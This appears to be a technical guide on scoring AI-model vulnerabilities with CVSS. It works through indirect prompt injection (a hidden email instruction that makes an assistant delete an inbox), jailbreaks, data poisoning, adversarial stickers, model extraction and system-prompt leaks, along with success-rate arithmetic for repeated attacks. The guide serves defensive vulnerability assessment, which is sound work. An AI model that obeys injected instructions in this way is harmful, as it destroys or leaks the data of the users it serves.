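All other records still appear in the NVD, with the lowest priority and no scheduled analysis. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

An unexploited flaw in a model may well fall outside the NVD's priorities. If the CNA, often the company that made the model, supplies a score, that will usually be the only one in the NVD. Otherwise, the record may have no score. That company knows the model best but has a commercial reason to prefer a low score, so readers should check the vector string and not rely on the score alone.

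Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record or a separate severity score, and NIST schedules requests for analysis as its resources allow. This arrangement may change again, since NIST asked the public in August 2026 how it should modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

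## Scoring how an attacker reaches and exploits a model

FIRST defined the exploitability metrics with packets, files and login accounts in mind. Some of the definitions fit models only loosely, so two careful scorers can write different vector strings for the same attack.

### Choosing the vulnerable system

The exploitability metrics all describe the vulnerable system, which v3.1 calls the vulnerable component, so the scorer must decide what that system is before setting any of them. The usual candidates are the model, the application around it, and the whole service that a customer uses. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, treats the model as one component of a larger system that may also include a user interface, databases and modules that process inputs and outputs.

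FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the v4.0 specification, treats a product as a system if it "serves a purpose or function from a consumer's perspective". Few customers use a bare set of weights, so the application or service usually fits this definition better than the model. The rule that makes a smart speaker's database part of the speaker also makes a model part of an email assistant if a company trained it for that assistant and uses it nowhere else. A hosted model that answers queries from thousands of unrelated applications is a separate system.

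Where the scorer draws the boundary can change the score. Suppose an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and when the owner of the inbox asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant deletes the whole inbox. This is an indirect prompt injection. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first on the 2026 list of risks to language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Suppose also that the scorer has already settled on a v3.1 vector with Attack Complexity Low, Privileges Required None, User Interaction Required, Integrity High and no other impact. Attack Vector and Scope still depend on the boundary.

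| Vulnerable system | Attack Vector | Scope | v3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service: mail server, assistant and model | Network | Unchanged | 6.5 (Medium) |
| The assistant, with the mail server as a separate system | Network | Changed | 7.4 (High) |
| The model, with the assistant as a separate program that passes it text | Local | Changed | 6.3 (Medium) |

The last row is scored Local because of a rule in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). If one system receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate, vulnerable system, the Attack Vector is Local. A flaw in a PDF reader is Local under v3.1 for the same reason.

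Scorers could dispute the second row. FIRST does not count harm to a subsequent system if the application already gives users "a valid path across the trust boundary", and an assistant with permission to manage the inbox arguably has one. A scorer who accepts this would keep Scope as Unchanged and get 6.5 again.

Published weights need a different approach because many products may contain the same file. The scorer can follow FIRST's guidance for software libraries, assuming a reasonable worst case and documenting the assumptions. In FIRST's example, an image conversion library has an Attack Vector of Network because programs would plausibly pass it pictures from strangers, even though the library only processes what other programs give it. The same reasoning applies to a downloadable image classifier.

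Anyone who builds the library into a product must rescore the flaw for that product. If the product only opens files on its own disk, the Attack Vector becomes Local. If the product never calls the faulty function, the score is zero.

For most prompt injections, the application is the best choice of vulnerable system, as the wording of CWE-1427 suggests. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a Luxembourg response centre's copy of the catalogue, lists 29 vulnerabilities under that type. The vulnerable system should also match the product named in the CVE record, because readers will assume that the vector string describes that product.

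### Attack Vector

A model that accepts queries over the internet has an Attack Vector of Network in both versions of CVSS, because the vulnerable system "is bound to the network stack".

The Attack Vector value is less clear for a chatbot that only employees can reach. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* requires scorers to use Network even if the attacker has to be on the company's intranet. FIRST left that instruction out of v4.0, where Adjacent covers attacks from "within a secure or otherwise limited administrative domain". The vendor can still publish Network, since the same chatbot may be exposed to the internet elsewhere. A customer who keeps it on an isolated network can lower the value to Adjacent with the Environmental metrics.

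The Attack Vector value for a poisoned web page depends on which system fetches the page. If an assistant fetches it with its own browsing tool, the assistant receives the malicious text directly, so the value is Network. If the user saves the page and a separate desktop program reads the file, the value is Local. However, FIRST tells scorers to use Network when an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if the attacker doesn't launch it over one. FIRST's example is a local program that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to an outside server. Many prompt injections steal data this way. If the email assistant forwarded the inbox to the attacker instead of deleting it, even a scorer who had chosen the model as the vulnerable system could justify Network.

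No Attack Vector value fits an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's vision model. Physical requires the attacker to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable system", but the sign is not part of the car. Local requires "read/write/execute capabilities", which the attacker doesn't have in the usual sense. Adjacent covers attackers in "the same shared proximity", but FIRST's examples are radio links such as Bluetooth, and a camera has no protocol stack for the attack to use. Spring and colleagues chose Network when they scored the general weakness of classifiers trained by gradient descent.

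The choice of Attack Vector changes the score considerably. For an attack that only makes an image model give wrong answers, with Scope Unchanged and the other exploitability metrics at their most severe values, the v3.1 score is 7.5 for Network, 6.5 for Adjacent, 6.2 for Local and 4.6 for Physical. Attack Vector is a proxy for the number of possible attackers, and anyone who can walk up to a road sign can attack every car that passes it. That is closer to Adjacent than to Physical, for which FIRST's main example is an attacker who handles a computer to get its encryption keys. But the wording doesn't settle which value is correct, so the scorer should publish the reason along with the value.

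For a poisoned training set, the Attack Vector value depends on how the attacker adds the poisoned data. If the developers' software collects public web pages, the value is Network, because anyone can publish a page for it to collect. If the attacker has to change files on the training machine, the value is Local.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. They scored Attack Vector as Network for 55 attacks and as Local for the other, a poisoning attack called Best-of-Venom. For each attack, three AI systems proposed values, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the reasoning and averaged the results. When they tested the method on nine older CVE entries, it reproduced seven of the NVD's CVSS vectors exactly, but this is a weak test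 because the NVD's values may have been in the AI systems' training data. The vectors are therefore more useful as examples of plausible readings than as expert judgements.

### Attack Complexity

In CVSS v4.0, Attack Complexity is High only if the attack "depends on the evasion or circumvention of security-enhancing techniques in place". FIRST limits these to conditions "whose primary purpose is to increase security" or to make exploits harder to engineer, and adds that if the attacker does nothing about them, "the attack will always fail". Language models are commonly trained to refuse some requests and fitted with filters that screen their inputs, and both protections might qualify.

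There is a reasonable case for counting a safety-trained refusal, because the developers added it on purpose and an attacker normally has to find a way around it. But a refusal is a learned tendency, and models sometimes comply with a plain request they would usually decline, so the attack can succeed without extra work.

When the flaw under review is itself a jailbreak, the model's refusal is the protection that failed. If a login page accepts any password, the flaw does not get a lower score because the page had a login. Likewise, a jailbreak should have Attack Complexity Low if the prompt works when the attacker sends it.

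A High rating is easier to defend when the attacker has to get past the model's refusal to cause some other harm. For example, an attacker who wants a coding assistant to run malicious commands may first have to disguise the commands so that the model will write them. Refusal hardly matters for the email assistant, because deleting messages is an ordinary request that the model has no reason to refuse.

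An input filter is a better candidate for High. It is usually a separate program or a second model meant to block attacks. Missing some attacks shouldn't disqualify a filter under the "always fail" condition, because FIRST's model case of High is memory address randomisation, and an attacker can occasionally guess a randomised address. The value should be High if the filter is on by default and blocks the attack in its plain form, so that the attacker has to disguise it. If a customer added the filter, FIRST wants the customer to record it in the Environmental metrics, and the Base value stays Low.

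A supplier may add a filter to one version of a product but not to older ones. FIRST allows a separate Base score for each version, as long as each score is published with its full vector and the versions it covers. In its example, an attack has Low complexity on an old operating system and High complexity on a newer one with built-in protection. A supplier who publishes only one score must use the highest.

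Version 3.1 has a broader test, rating Attack Complexity High when an attack requires "some measurable amount of effort". FIRST notes that any amount is enough, and its examples include gathering details about the target's environment, winning a race condition and intercepting network traffic. Read literally, this test would make most adversarial examples High, because an attacker normally has to run many calculations or queries to produce one. But if the attacker can repeat the attack with the same result, it also fits the definition of Low.

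NVD analysts appear to use a narrower test than FIRST's. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), an analyst entered Low for CVE-2025-58175, which GitHub had scored High, because there was no race condition, implementation-specific secret or interception of traffic. NVD gave the same reason for CVE-2024-45744, and in another case it changed Low to High after finding that the attacker had to intercept traffic. Most attacks on models involve none of the three, so a scorer who follows this practice will usually enter Low. However, FIRST's list also includes "advanced exploit mitigation techniques", which could cover a good input filter.

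Mansour Bahar and Wazan set Attack Complexity to High for 27 of the 56 attacks, and it was the only CVSS metric that they found to vary much. Their eight evasion attacks, which are adversarial examples for text, have identical vectors apart from this metric. The five with Low complexity score 7.5 (High severity), and the three with High complexity score 5.9 (Medium severity). If scorers can't agree on what counts as complexity, a difference like this may be due more to the scorer's judgment than to the attack.

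Rate limits, which cap how many queries a customer may send, can slow model extraction. FIRST lists them among the default defences that the attacker already knows about. A limit that only slows the copying doesn't justify rating Attack Complexity High in v4.0, because the metric doesn't depend on time or the number of attempts. High is defensible if the service detects and blocks bulk copying, so that the attacker must disguise the queries or spread them over many accounts.

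### An attacker who already knows the target

Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses the model's weights and black-box if it needs only the ability to send queries. The difference matters in practice because few people have access to the weights of a commercial model. CVSS scores mostly don't reflect it, because scorers must assume that the attacker already knows the target. Version 4.0 goes further by having them assume "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability". In both versions, an attack that succeeds every time has Low complexity "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities".

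How much of the attacker's effort counts depends on what the scorer treats as the vulnerability. If it is one string of text that gets past a chatbot's restrictions, an attacker with perfect knowledge already has the string and only has to paste it in, so the weeks a researcher spent finding it do not count. If the vulnerability is the model's general weakness to such strings, the attacker still has to produce one, and under v3.1 that work could count as preparation. The first reading is better for a CVE entry, which should describe a specific flaw that others can reproduce.

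The weights could also count as a secret. In v4.0, Attack Complexity is High if the attacker must first obtain a target-specific secret, meaning information that "cannot be obtained through any amount of reconnaissance". This leads to different values in different situations:

- If the developer has published the weights, there is no secret and the value is Low.
- If the weights are private but the attacker can develop the attack through queries or on a similar model, the attacker doesn't need the secret, and the value is again Low.
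- If the attack works only with the exact private weights, High is defensible.

Even the last case may not meet FIRST's condition that the attacker must obtain the secret again for each target, because a hosted model has one set of weights for all its customers, so one theft is enough. The condition fits better where each customer has a separately trained model. If the attacker would steal the weights through another vulnerability, the scorer can also treat the two flaws as a chain. FIRST allows a combined score for a chain, using the least restrictive exploitability values and the most severe impacts, provided that the scorer also lists the individual flaws and their scores.

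Mansour Bahar and Wazan seem to have treated access to the weights as an obstacle. They set Attack Complexity to High for five of the eight white-box jailbreaks but only one of the eight black-box ones. Applying the assumed-knowledge rule more strictly would change some of these scores considerably. Their vector for GCG, a white-box jailbreak, scores 7.5, and changing Attack Complexity to Low raises it to 9.3, which is Critical.

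The rule makes sense for ordinary software, where one expert can write an exploit and thousands of others can run it. It works equally well for a jailbreak prompt that anyone can copy. It works less well for an attack that needs new calculations on the model's weights for every input, because publishing one example doesn't let unskilled attackers make another. CVSS has no metric for the skill this takes. The Exploit Maturity metric lets a customer record whether attack tools are available, but not how difficult the attack is.

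### Attack Requirements

Attack Requirements, a metric found only in v4.0, covers conditions that "emerge naturally" rather than as defences. For an attack using a road sign, these include the light and the camera angle. For an assistant that searches a company's documents before answering, one condition is that the search returns the attacker's document from among thousands.

Attack Requirements is None if the attacker can carry out the attack "under all or most instances of the vulnerability". A sticker that works in most normal driving therefore scores None, while one that works only at dusk from one lane scores Present. In the document example, an attacker who can write a page that matches very common questions may be able to rely on the search returning it, which supports None. Present is more accurate if the attack depends on someone asking about one obscure product.

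If an attack works only in a certain configuration, FIRST tells the scorer to assume that configuration is in use. For example, if an assistant is vulnerable only when its browsing tool is on, the scorer assumes the tool is on and does not set Attack Requirements to Present just because the attack needs it. A customer who has turned browsing off can record this in the Environmental metrics.

Data poisoning usually depends on the developers collecting the attacker's data, keeping it through any cleaning and then training on it. Attack Requirements can reasonably be scored as Present if they retrain rarely or take only a small sample from each source, and as None if the model learns continuously from whatever its users submit.

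Attack Requirements is hardest to score when a model's answers vary randomly, so that the same prompt works on some attempts and fails on others. Scoring this case involves the attack success rate. The choice between Attack Requirements and Attack Complexity affects the vector more than the score, because CVSS v4.0 groups the two metrics together. Under v3.1, conditions such as the light on a road sign can only count toward Attack Complexity.

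### Privileges Required

A chatbot that anyone can use without an account has a Privileges Required value of None. Many services require an account but let anyone create one. In v4.0, FIRST says that such accounts generally do not count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves access as part of the attack. FIRST did not include that guidance in v3.1, so a v3.1 scorer could enter Low for such a service. If an employer or administrator has to grant the account, the value is Low in both versions.

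For indirect prompt injection, Privileges Required depends on the access an attacker needs to place text where the model will read it. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, so those routes need no privileges. A shared document store that only employees can edit normally scores Low, and one that only administrators can edit scores High.

The score also depends on what counts as the vulnerable system, because the definition of None refers to "settings or files of the vulnerable system". A document store that exists only to supply the assistant is part of the assistant, so write access to it is a privilege. A company wiki that employees also read directly is arguably a separate system, and a strict scorer could then enter None because the attacker needs no access to the assistant itself. Low is more informative because it shows that an outsider can't carry out the attack unaided, but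 to justify it fully, the scorer has to include the wiki in the vulnerable system.

The same distinctions apply to training data. An attacker needs no privileges to poison it through public web pages, Low privileges through a labelling contractor's account, and High privileges through control of the data pipeline. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated the privileges required as Low for four of their eight poisoning attacks and None for the other four.

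### User Interaction

User Interaction concerns only people other than the attacker. This is easy to get wrong with a chatbot because someone is always typing to it. Mansour Bahar and Wazan corrected the metric to None for several jailbreaks after Llama 3.2, one of the three AI systems they used, marked them as requiring interaction because the attacker had to talk to the model.

In the email example, the attack works only after the owner of the inbox asks for a summary. User Interaction is therefore Required in v3.1. In v4.0 it is Passive, because the owner's part in the attack is "involuntary". The owner asks a normal question and doesn't know that the attacker's text is in the inbox.

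The value Active is for "specific, conscious interactions", so it applies if the victim has to paste in a prompt that the attacker supplied. It also applies if the assistant asks permission before deleting anything and the victim clicks to approve, because FIRST lists accepting a prompt or warning as an example. A confirmation step can therefore change the value from Passive to Active, even if most users approve without reading.

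The User Interaction metric should be None for an agent that processes each message as it arrives, since the attacker can start the attack at will by sending one. The right value is less clear for an assistant that prepares a summary every night at its owner's request. FIRST's description of the metric includes a "user-initiated process", which supports Passive, but nobody has to do anything after the initial setup, which supports None.

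Scorers also need to avoid counting user interaction twice. In v3.1, Attack Complexity "excludes any requirements for user interaction". Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored four of their eight prompt injections as requiring user interaction, and gave all four an Attack Complexity of High. They may have had other reasons for that value, but if user interaction was the only one, Attack Complexity should be Low, and the two attacks with Scope Unchanged would rise from 5.9 (Medium) to 7.1 (High).

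User Interaction is also hard to score for poisoning and road sign attacks, because somebody has to train the model or drive the car. One of FIRST's v3.1 examples of Required is an exploit that works only while an administrator installs the software, and a training run is similar. In v4.0, FIRST scores User Interaction as Passive when a user runs an application that calls a malicious file an attacker has planted, which resembles using a poisoned model. But if the model is already in service and the attacker supplies the hidden trigger, no one else has to act, and None is defensible. A road sign attack fits Passive if a driver must pass the sign in the ordinary course of driving, and None if a driverless car passes it on its normal route.

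### Values for four types of attack

The table gives v4.0 values unless otherwise noted. Where it lists alternatives, the details in a real vulnerability report will usually rule some out, and the scorer should state the assumption behind any choice that remains.

| | Adversarial example | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable system | The product that acts on the model's output, or the weights if many products share them | The application that builds the prompt | The trained model together with the process that collects its data | The service that answers queries |
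| Attack Vector | Network for uploaded inputs. For a sticker, Adjacent is closest, but scorers could defend any value | Network if the application fetches the text or sends data out. Local if it reads a saved file and sends nothing | Network for public sources. Local if the attacker must change files on the training machine | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low. High if a default detector blocks simpler attacks, or if only the exact private weights will do | Low. High if the attacker must disguise the text to pass a default filter | Low. High if the attacker must get past checks designed to catch poisoned data | Low, even with a rate limit. High if the attacker must evade detection of bulk copying |
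| Attack Complexity in v3.1 | Low if one input works repeatedly. High if the scorer counts the work of producing it | Low. High for a filter or for uncertain retrieval | High if success depends on the training schedule. Low if the model learns from all submissions | Low. High if the scorer counts preparation, such as work to avoid detection |
| Attack Requirements | None for digital inputs. Present if a sticker needs particular light or angles | None if the model will read the text anyway. Present if an unusual search must return it | Present if the data may never reach training. None if the model learns continuously | None |
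| Privileges Required | None in most cases | None for email and public pages. Low for a store that employees can edit, High for one that only administrators can | None for public data. Low for a contributor's account, High for control of the pipeline | None if anyone can open an account. Low if someone else must grant it |
| User Interaction | None if the attacker submits the input. Passive if a driver must pass the sign | Passive for a normal question. Active if the victim must approve an action, None if the agent reads messages unprompted | None if the attacker supplies the trigger. Passive if the harm depends on a victim's ordinary use | None |

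## Scoring attacks that succeed only some of the time

An attack on a machine learning model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. CVSS has no metric for this rate. In the Base score, a scorer can only mark an attack as unreliable, so an attack that works nine times in ten gets the same mark as one that works once in a hundred.

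### Why the same attack works and then fails

Suppose a tester sends malicious emails to an email assistant 1,000 times, and the assistant deletes the inbox 50 times. Several quite different situations could produce this 5% success rate.

An attack may succeed only some of the time because of sampling, the random variation in a model's output for the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and most products then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore make an assistant delete the inbox in one run and write a harmless summary in another. Image classifiers usually have no such random step, so they give the same answer for the same picture every time.

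The success rate can also vary between inputs. A method for altering pictures might fool a classifier every time on 5% of them and never on the other 95%, however often the attacker submits them.

Finally, an attack's success rate can vary between model versions. The supplier of a hosted model can change it without telling customers, so a published rate may be out of date before anyone outside the company notices. FIRST allows a separate Base score for each version, but these scores help only if customers can tell which version they are using.

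### Repeated attempts in FIRST's definitions

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* rates Attack Complexity as High when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, and gives "repeated exploitation to win a race condition" as an example. Sampling fits the definition well, since the attacker can't control the random choice and may have to send the email many times. FIRST also lists "repeatable, deterministic success" as a case for Low, and a sampled attack is not deterministic.

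Scorers apply the definition differently. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, interprets Low as meaning that the exploit code works every time, and High as including attacks that need several attempts. Under this interpretation, any attack that sometimes fails because of sampling is High.

NVD analysts appear to look for a specific obstacle before rating Attack Complexity High, such as the race condition that led NVD to raise the rating for CVE-2024-36304 from Low to High. Random sampling of a model's output is not a race condition, so an analyst might well enter Low for an attack that works one time in twenty.

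Version 4.0 moves repeated attempts from Attack Complexity to Attack Requirements. FIRST says an attack "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all" if the attacker does nothing about the conditions this metric covers. It adds that an attacker exploiting a race condition may have to launch the attack several times against a single target.

This wording could support either value for a sampled attack:

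- Present fits because sampling is part of how the product normally runs, has no security purpose and is outside the attacker's full control.
- None fits if "all or most instances of the vulnerability" means most installations, because the attacker can send the email to every one of them.

Present is the better choice, since the race condition example involves repeated attempts on one target. But FIRST doesn't say what percentage counts as "most", so an attack that works 70% of the time could be scored either way.

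The comparison with race conditions works less well for variation between inputs. Timing changes from one attempt to the next, so an attacker who keeps trying can expect to win the race eventually, but a picture that fails to fool a deterministic classifier will fail every time. If the attacker can replace it with a picture that works, the scorer should score the working picture, and the attack is repeatable. If success depends on something the attacker can't choose, such as how the victim words a question to the assistant, Present is again reasonable.

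### How much the score changes

For the web application flaw that scores 9.8 in v3.1, changing Attack Complexity from Low to High lowers its weight from 0.77 to 0.44. Exploitability falls from 3.887 to 2.221, while Impact stays at 5.873. The sum is 8.094, which rounds up to 8.1. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time both score 8.1 if the scorer enters High for both.

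CVSS version 2.0 allowed for slightly more degrees of difficulty. It called the metric Access Complexity and included a Medium value for "somewhat specialized" conditions, according to CERT/CC's *attack complexity*, a reference page that reproduces the definitions.

In v4.0, the same flaw starts at 9.3. Setting Attack Requirements to Present moves it to a macrovector listed at 9.2 in Debian's *constants4.py*, a Python calculator's copy of the v4.0 lookup table.

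The table repeats the calculation for three other flaws. The v4.0 scores use the interpolation method in the calculator code from FIRST and Red Hat (2023). All four flaws have an Attack Vector of Network and need no privileges, and none harms other systems.

| Flaw | v3.1: Attack Complexity Low → High | v4.0: Attack Requirements None → Present |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the web application | 9.8 → 8.1 | 9.3 → 9.2 |
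| The same, but a user must do something ordinary first | 8.8 → 7.5 | 8.7 → 7.7 |
| A model gives wrong outputs (Integrity High only) | 7.5 → 5.9 | 8.7 → 8.2 |
| An email assistant deletes the inbox after its owner asks for a summary (Integrity High only) | 6.5 → 5.3 | 7.1 → 6.0 |

The reduction ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 points in v3.1 and from 0.1 to 1.1 in v4.0. Its size depends on the other metrics, not on the success rate. In v4.0, for instance, if exploiting the web application flaw also requires an ordinary user action, the reduction rises from 0.1 to 1.0, even though that action is unrelated to how often the attack fails.

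Whether the severity rating drops can also depend on the CVSS version. The attack that makes a model give wrong outputs drops from High to Medium in v3.1 but stays High in v4.0. The attack on the email assistant stays Medium in v3.1 but drops from High to Medium in v4.0.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Checkmarx's *CVSS v4.0*, a security vendor's introduction to that version, works through CVE-2024-6387, a race condition in the remote login software OpenSSH. An attacker who wins the race may be able to run commands with full privileges. The flaw scores 8.1 (High) in v3.1 and 9.2 (Critical) in v4.0. Checkmarx attributes the change to better granularity and awareness of context. A simpler explanation is that v4.0 deducts much less for a race condition. A flaw with the same impacts but no race scores 9.8 in v3.1 and 9.3 in v4.0, so the race lowers the score by 1.7 points in v3.1 and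 0.1 in v4.0.

### The arithmetic of retries

A low success rate protects a system only if the attacker has few attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

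```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a 5% attack tried 50 times, 0.95^50 is about 0.077, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

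Suppose a supplier retrains its model and reduces an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. This is a large improvement against an attacker who has only one attempt, but an attacker with 100 attempts still has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The supplier would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.1% to keep an attacker with 50 attempts below a 5% chance of success.

### When attempts are not independent

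The formula can be badly wrong if the tester's 5% is an average over inputs with different success rates. The next table shows three sets of malicious emails, each with an average success rate of 5%.

| Set of emails | A random email, sent once | A random email, sent 50 times | The best email, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every email works 5% of the time | 5% | 92% | 5% |
| One email in ten works half the time, the others never | 5% | 10% | 50% |
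| One email in twenty works every time, the others never | 5% | 5% | 100% |

If an attacker picks one email at random and keeps sending it, uneven success rates make retries less useful than the formula predicts. In the last row, retries do not help at all. But if the attacker picks a new email at random from a large set for each attempt, the chance of success over 50 attempts is 92% in all three rows.

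The right-hand column matters most for CVSS, because scorers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the vulnerability. In the last row, such an attacker sends the email that always works, so Attack Requirements should be None (assuming nothing else gets in the way). In the first row, every email is unreliable, so Present is the better value. The two sets should therefore get different vector strings, even though their average success rates are the same.

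The chance of success can also change from one attempt to the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. An attacker who rewords the email after each failure may raise the later values. A service that blocks an account after ten failed attempts reduces every value after the tenth to zero, so an attack with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding per account.

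The single-attempt success rate is the right one to use when an attacker gets only one attempt. A sticker on a road sign has one chance with each car that passes. An attacker who emails a careful person may also have only one, because a failed attack leaves a suspicious message in the inbox that the person can read and report.

However, one attempt per victim can still mean many attempts overall. If the attacker sends an email that works 5% of the time once to each of 1,000 similar inboxes, about 50 of the owners will probably lose their mail. The optional v4.0 metric Automatable covers attacks that an attacker can "reliably automate". It's unclear whether that includes an attack where a script can send every email but only one in twenty works.

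### Does the worst-case assumption justify leaving out the rate?

A defender of CVSS could argue that the success rate doesn't belong in a Base score, because the score measures severity under a reasonable worst case, not the likelihood of an attack. Scorers already rate unreliable exploits of ordinary software without estimating how often they work. The success rate also changes whenever the supplier updates a model, but FIRST wants Base metrics to stay constant over time.

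The standard's guidance on Availability also supports this defence. In both versions, FIRST rates the Availability impact as High if each successful attack leaks only a little memory but repeated attacks eventually stop the service. This example involves repeated successes rather than repeated failures, but it suggests that scorers should consider what a persistent attacker can achieve.

The defence holds for a public chatbot that anyone can query cheaply. An attacker who can try an attack that works 5% of the time 50 times over will probably succeed, so a reduction as small as the 0.1 that v4.0 takes off the web application flaw looks about right. The 1.7 that v3.1 takes off may be too large.

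It works less well when the attacker has only one attempt. FIRST's worst-case assumption is about the impact of an attack "across different deployed environments", not the number of attempts. Scorers are also supposed to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can reach, and they could reasonably be confident about a 92% chance but hardly about a 5% chance. The impact metrics have no option for occasional damage, and entering no impact would give a score of zero to a flaw that deletes one inbox in twenty, which is clearly wrong.

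The comparison with ordinary software is also limited because retraining a model often only lowers an attack's success rate. The size of that drop is the main thing customers need to know about the fix. If a supplier reduces the rate from 90% to 5%, a scorer who follows the Eclipse Foundation's reading of v3.1 enters High both times, so the score does not change. A v4.0 scorer who counts 90% as "most" might change Attack Requirements from None to Present, which would lower the score of a flaw like the one in the web application by only 0.1.

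Other CVSS metrics don't record how often an attack succeeds either. Exploit Maturity's three values depend on public code, tools and known attacks. None of them records reliability, although FIRST's description of the metric mentions exploit code that develops from a demonstration into something that works consistently. Customers who test an attack on their own installation can override the supplier's Attack Requirements value, but only with one of the same two values. OWASP's AIVSS adds a separate factor for non-determinism on top of a CVSS score.

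CVSS can measure severity fairly well when an attacker has many attempts and at least one available input sometimes works. It is a poor guide to severity when the attacker has only one attempt, and to how much a partial fix has helped.

### What to publish with the vector string

A CVSS vector string has a fixed list of metrics, so the supplier has to put the success rate in the text of the advisory. To make the rate usable, the advisory should include:

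- **Success rate:** the number of successes and the number of attempts, along with what counted as a success.
- **Attempts:** how many times the tester tried each input, and whether the tester reworded it after a failure.
- **Input set:** how many inputs there were, how the tester chose them, and the separate result for each one.
- **Model version:** the exact version, its sampling settings, and the filters and tools that were switched on.
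- **Date:** when the test took place, especially for a hosted model that may have changed since.

The number of test attempts matters because a small test gives only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If an attack works once in 20 independent attempts, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Across that range, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts goes from roughly 6% to almost 100%. With 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

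A test with no successes needs the same caution. After 50 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be nearly 6%, and at that rate another 50 attempts would probably include a success. Lowering that plausible maximum to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

For the email assistant, a v4.0 advisory might give the vector string CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N and a score of 6.0. The accompanying text could report that a tester sent 20 emails 50 times each, resetting the inbox and the assistant after every attempt. The assistant deleted the inbox in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The most effective email worked 15 times out of 50, and 12 never worked. The text would also include the assistant's version, its settings and the date of the test.

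With these details, a customer can work out the chances for their own situation. The average rate of 5% suggests that an attacker with ten attempts has a 40% chance of success. An attacker who knows which email works best has a 30% chance per attempt, which gives a 97% chance over ten attempts. The tester should run that email again before the supplier publishes the 30% figure, because the best result out of 20 is often partly luck.

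## Scoring the harm a manipulated model does

When an attack on a model succeeds, the scorer has to describe the damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each of the three can be None, Low or High. Suppose the exploitability metrics all have their most severe values and the attack harms only one of the three properties, in the vulnerable system alone. A High loss then scores 7.5 in v3.1 and 8.7 in v4.0, a Low loss scores 5.3 and 6.9, and None scores 0.0 in both. Deciding whether there is any loss at all therefore changes the score much more than deciding how large it is. (The v4.0 scores come from the lookup table in Debian's Python calculator and the interpolation steps in a Perl calculator that Debian also distributes.)

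### Confidentiality: training data, weights and prompts

FIRST applies Confidentiality to "the information managed by the system". The loss is High if the attacker gets all of that information, or only part of it but with "a direct, serious impact", as with an administrator's password. It is Low if the disclosure causes no direct, serious loss and the attacker either can't control which restricted information comes out or gets only a limited amount or kind.

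Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it when prompted. An attacker usually can't choose which passages come out, so Low is the normal value for leaked training data. High is defensible if the passages include working passwords or patient records, and None if the model learned only from public documents. Some attacks reveal only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That loss is also normally Low, but High is defensible if a clinic trained the model on patients with one disease, because membership then reveals a diagnosis.

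An attacker who obtains an exact copy of private weights has the main information a hosted model holds, so the confidentiality impact is High. A copy of the model's behaviour, made by collecting its answers, is harder to score. Low is the better value for a rough copy, because the answers together reveal something the owner meant to restrict, though a strict scorer could enter None because the attacker was allowed to see each answer. High fits a copy good enough to replace the original. If the owner has published the weights, copying them causes no loss of confidentiality. The scorer should leave out attacks that somebody might later develop using the copy, as FIRST leaves out what an attacker might do with a stolen password.

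A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to a model, which the application places before the user's text. Exposing the prompt is a Low loss if the operator wanted it kept private but it contains nothing sensitive. The loss is High if the prompt contains a working key to another system, and None if the operator has already published the prompt.

Some leaks come from the tools around the model. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot look up another customer's order. A Low rating for confidentiality loss is reasonable if the attacker can see only that one order, but the loss is High if they can work through the order numbers and collect every order.

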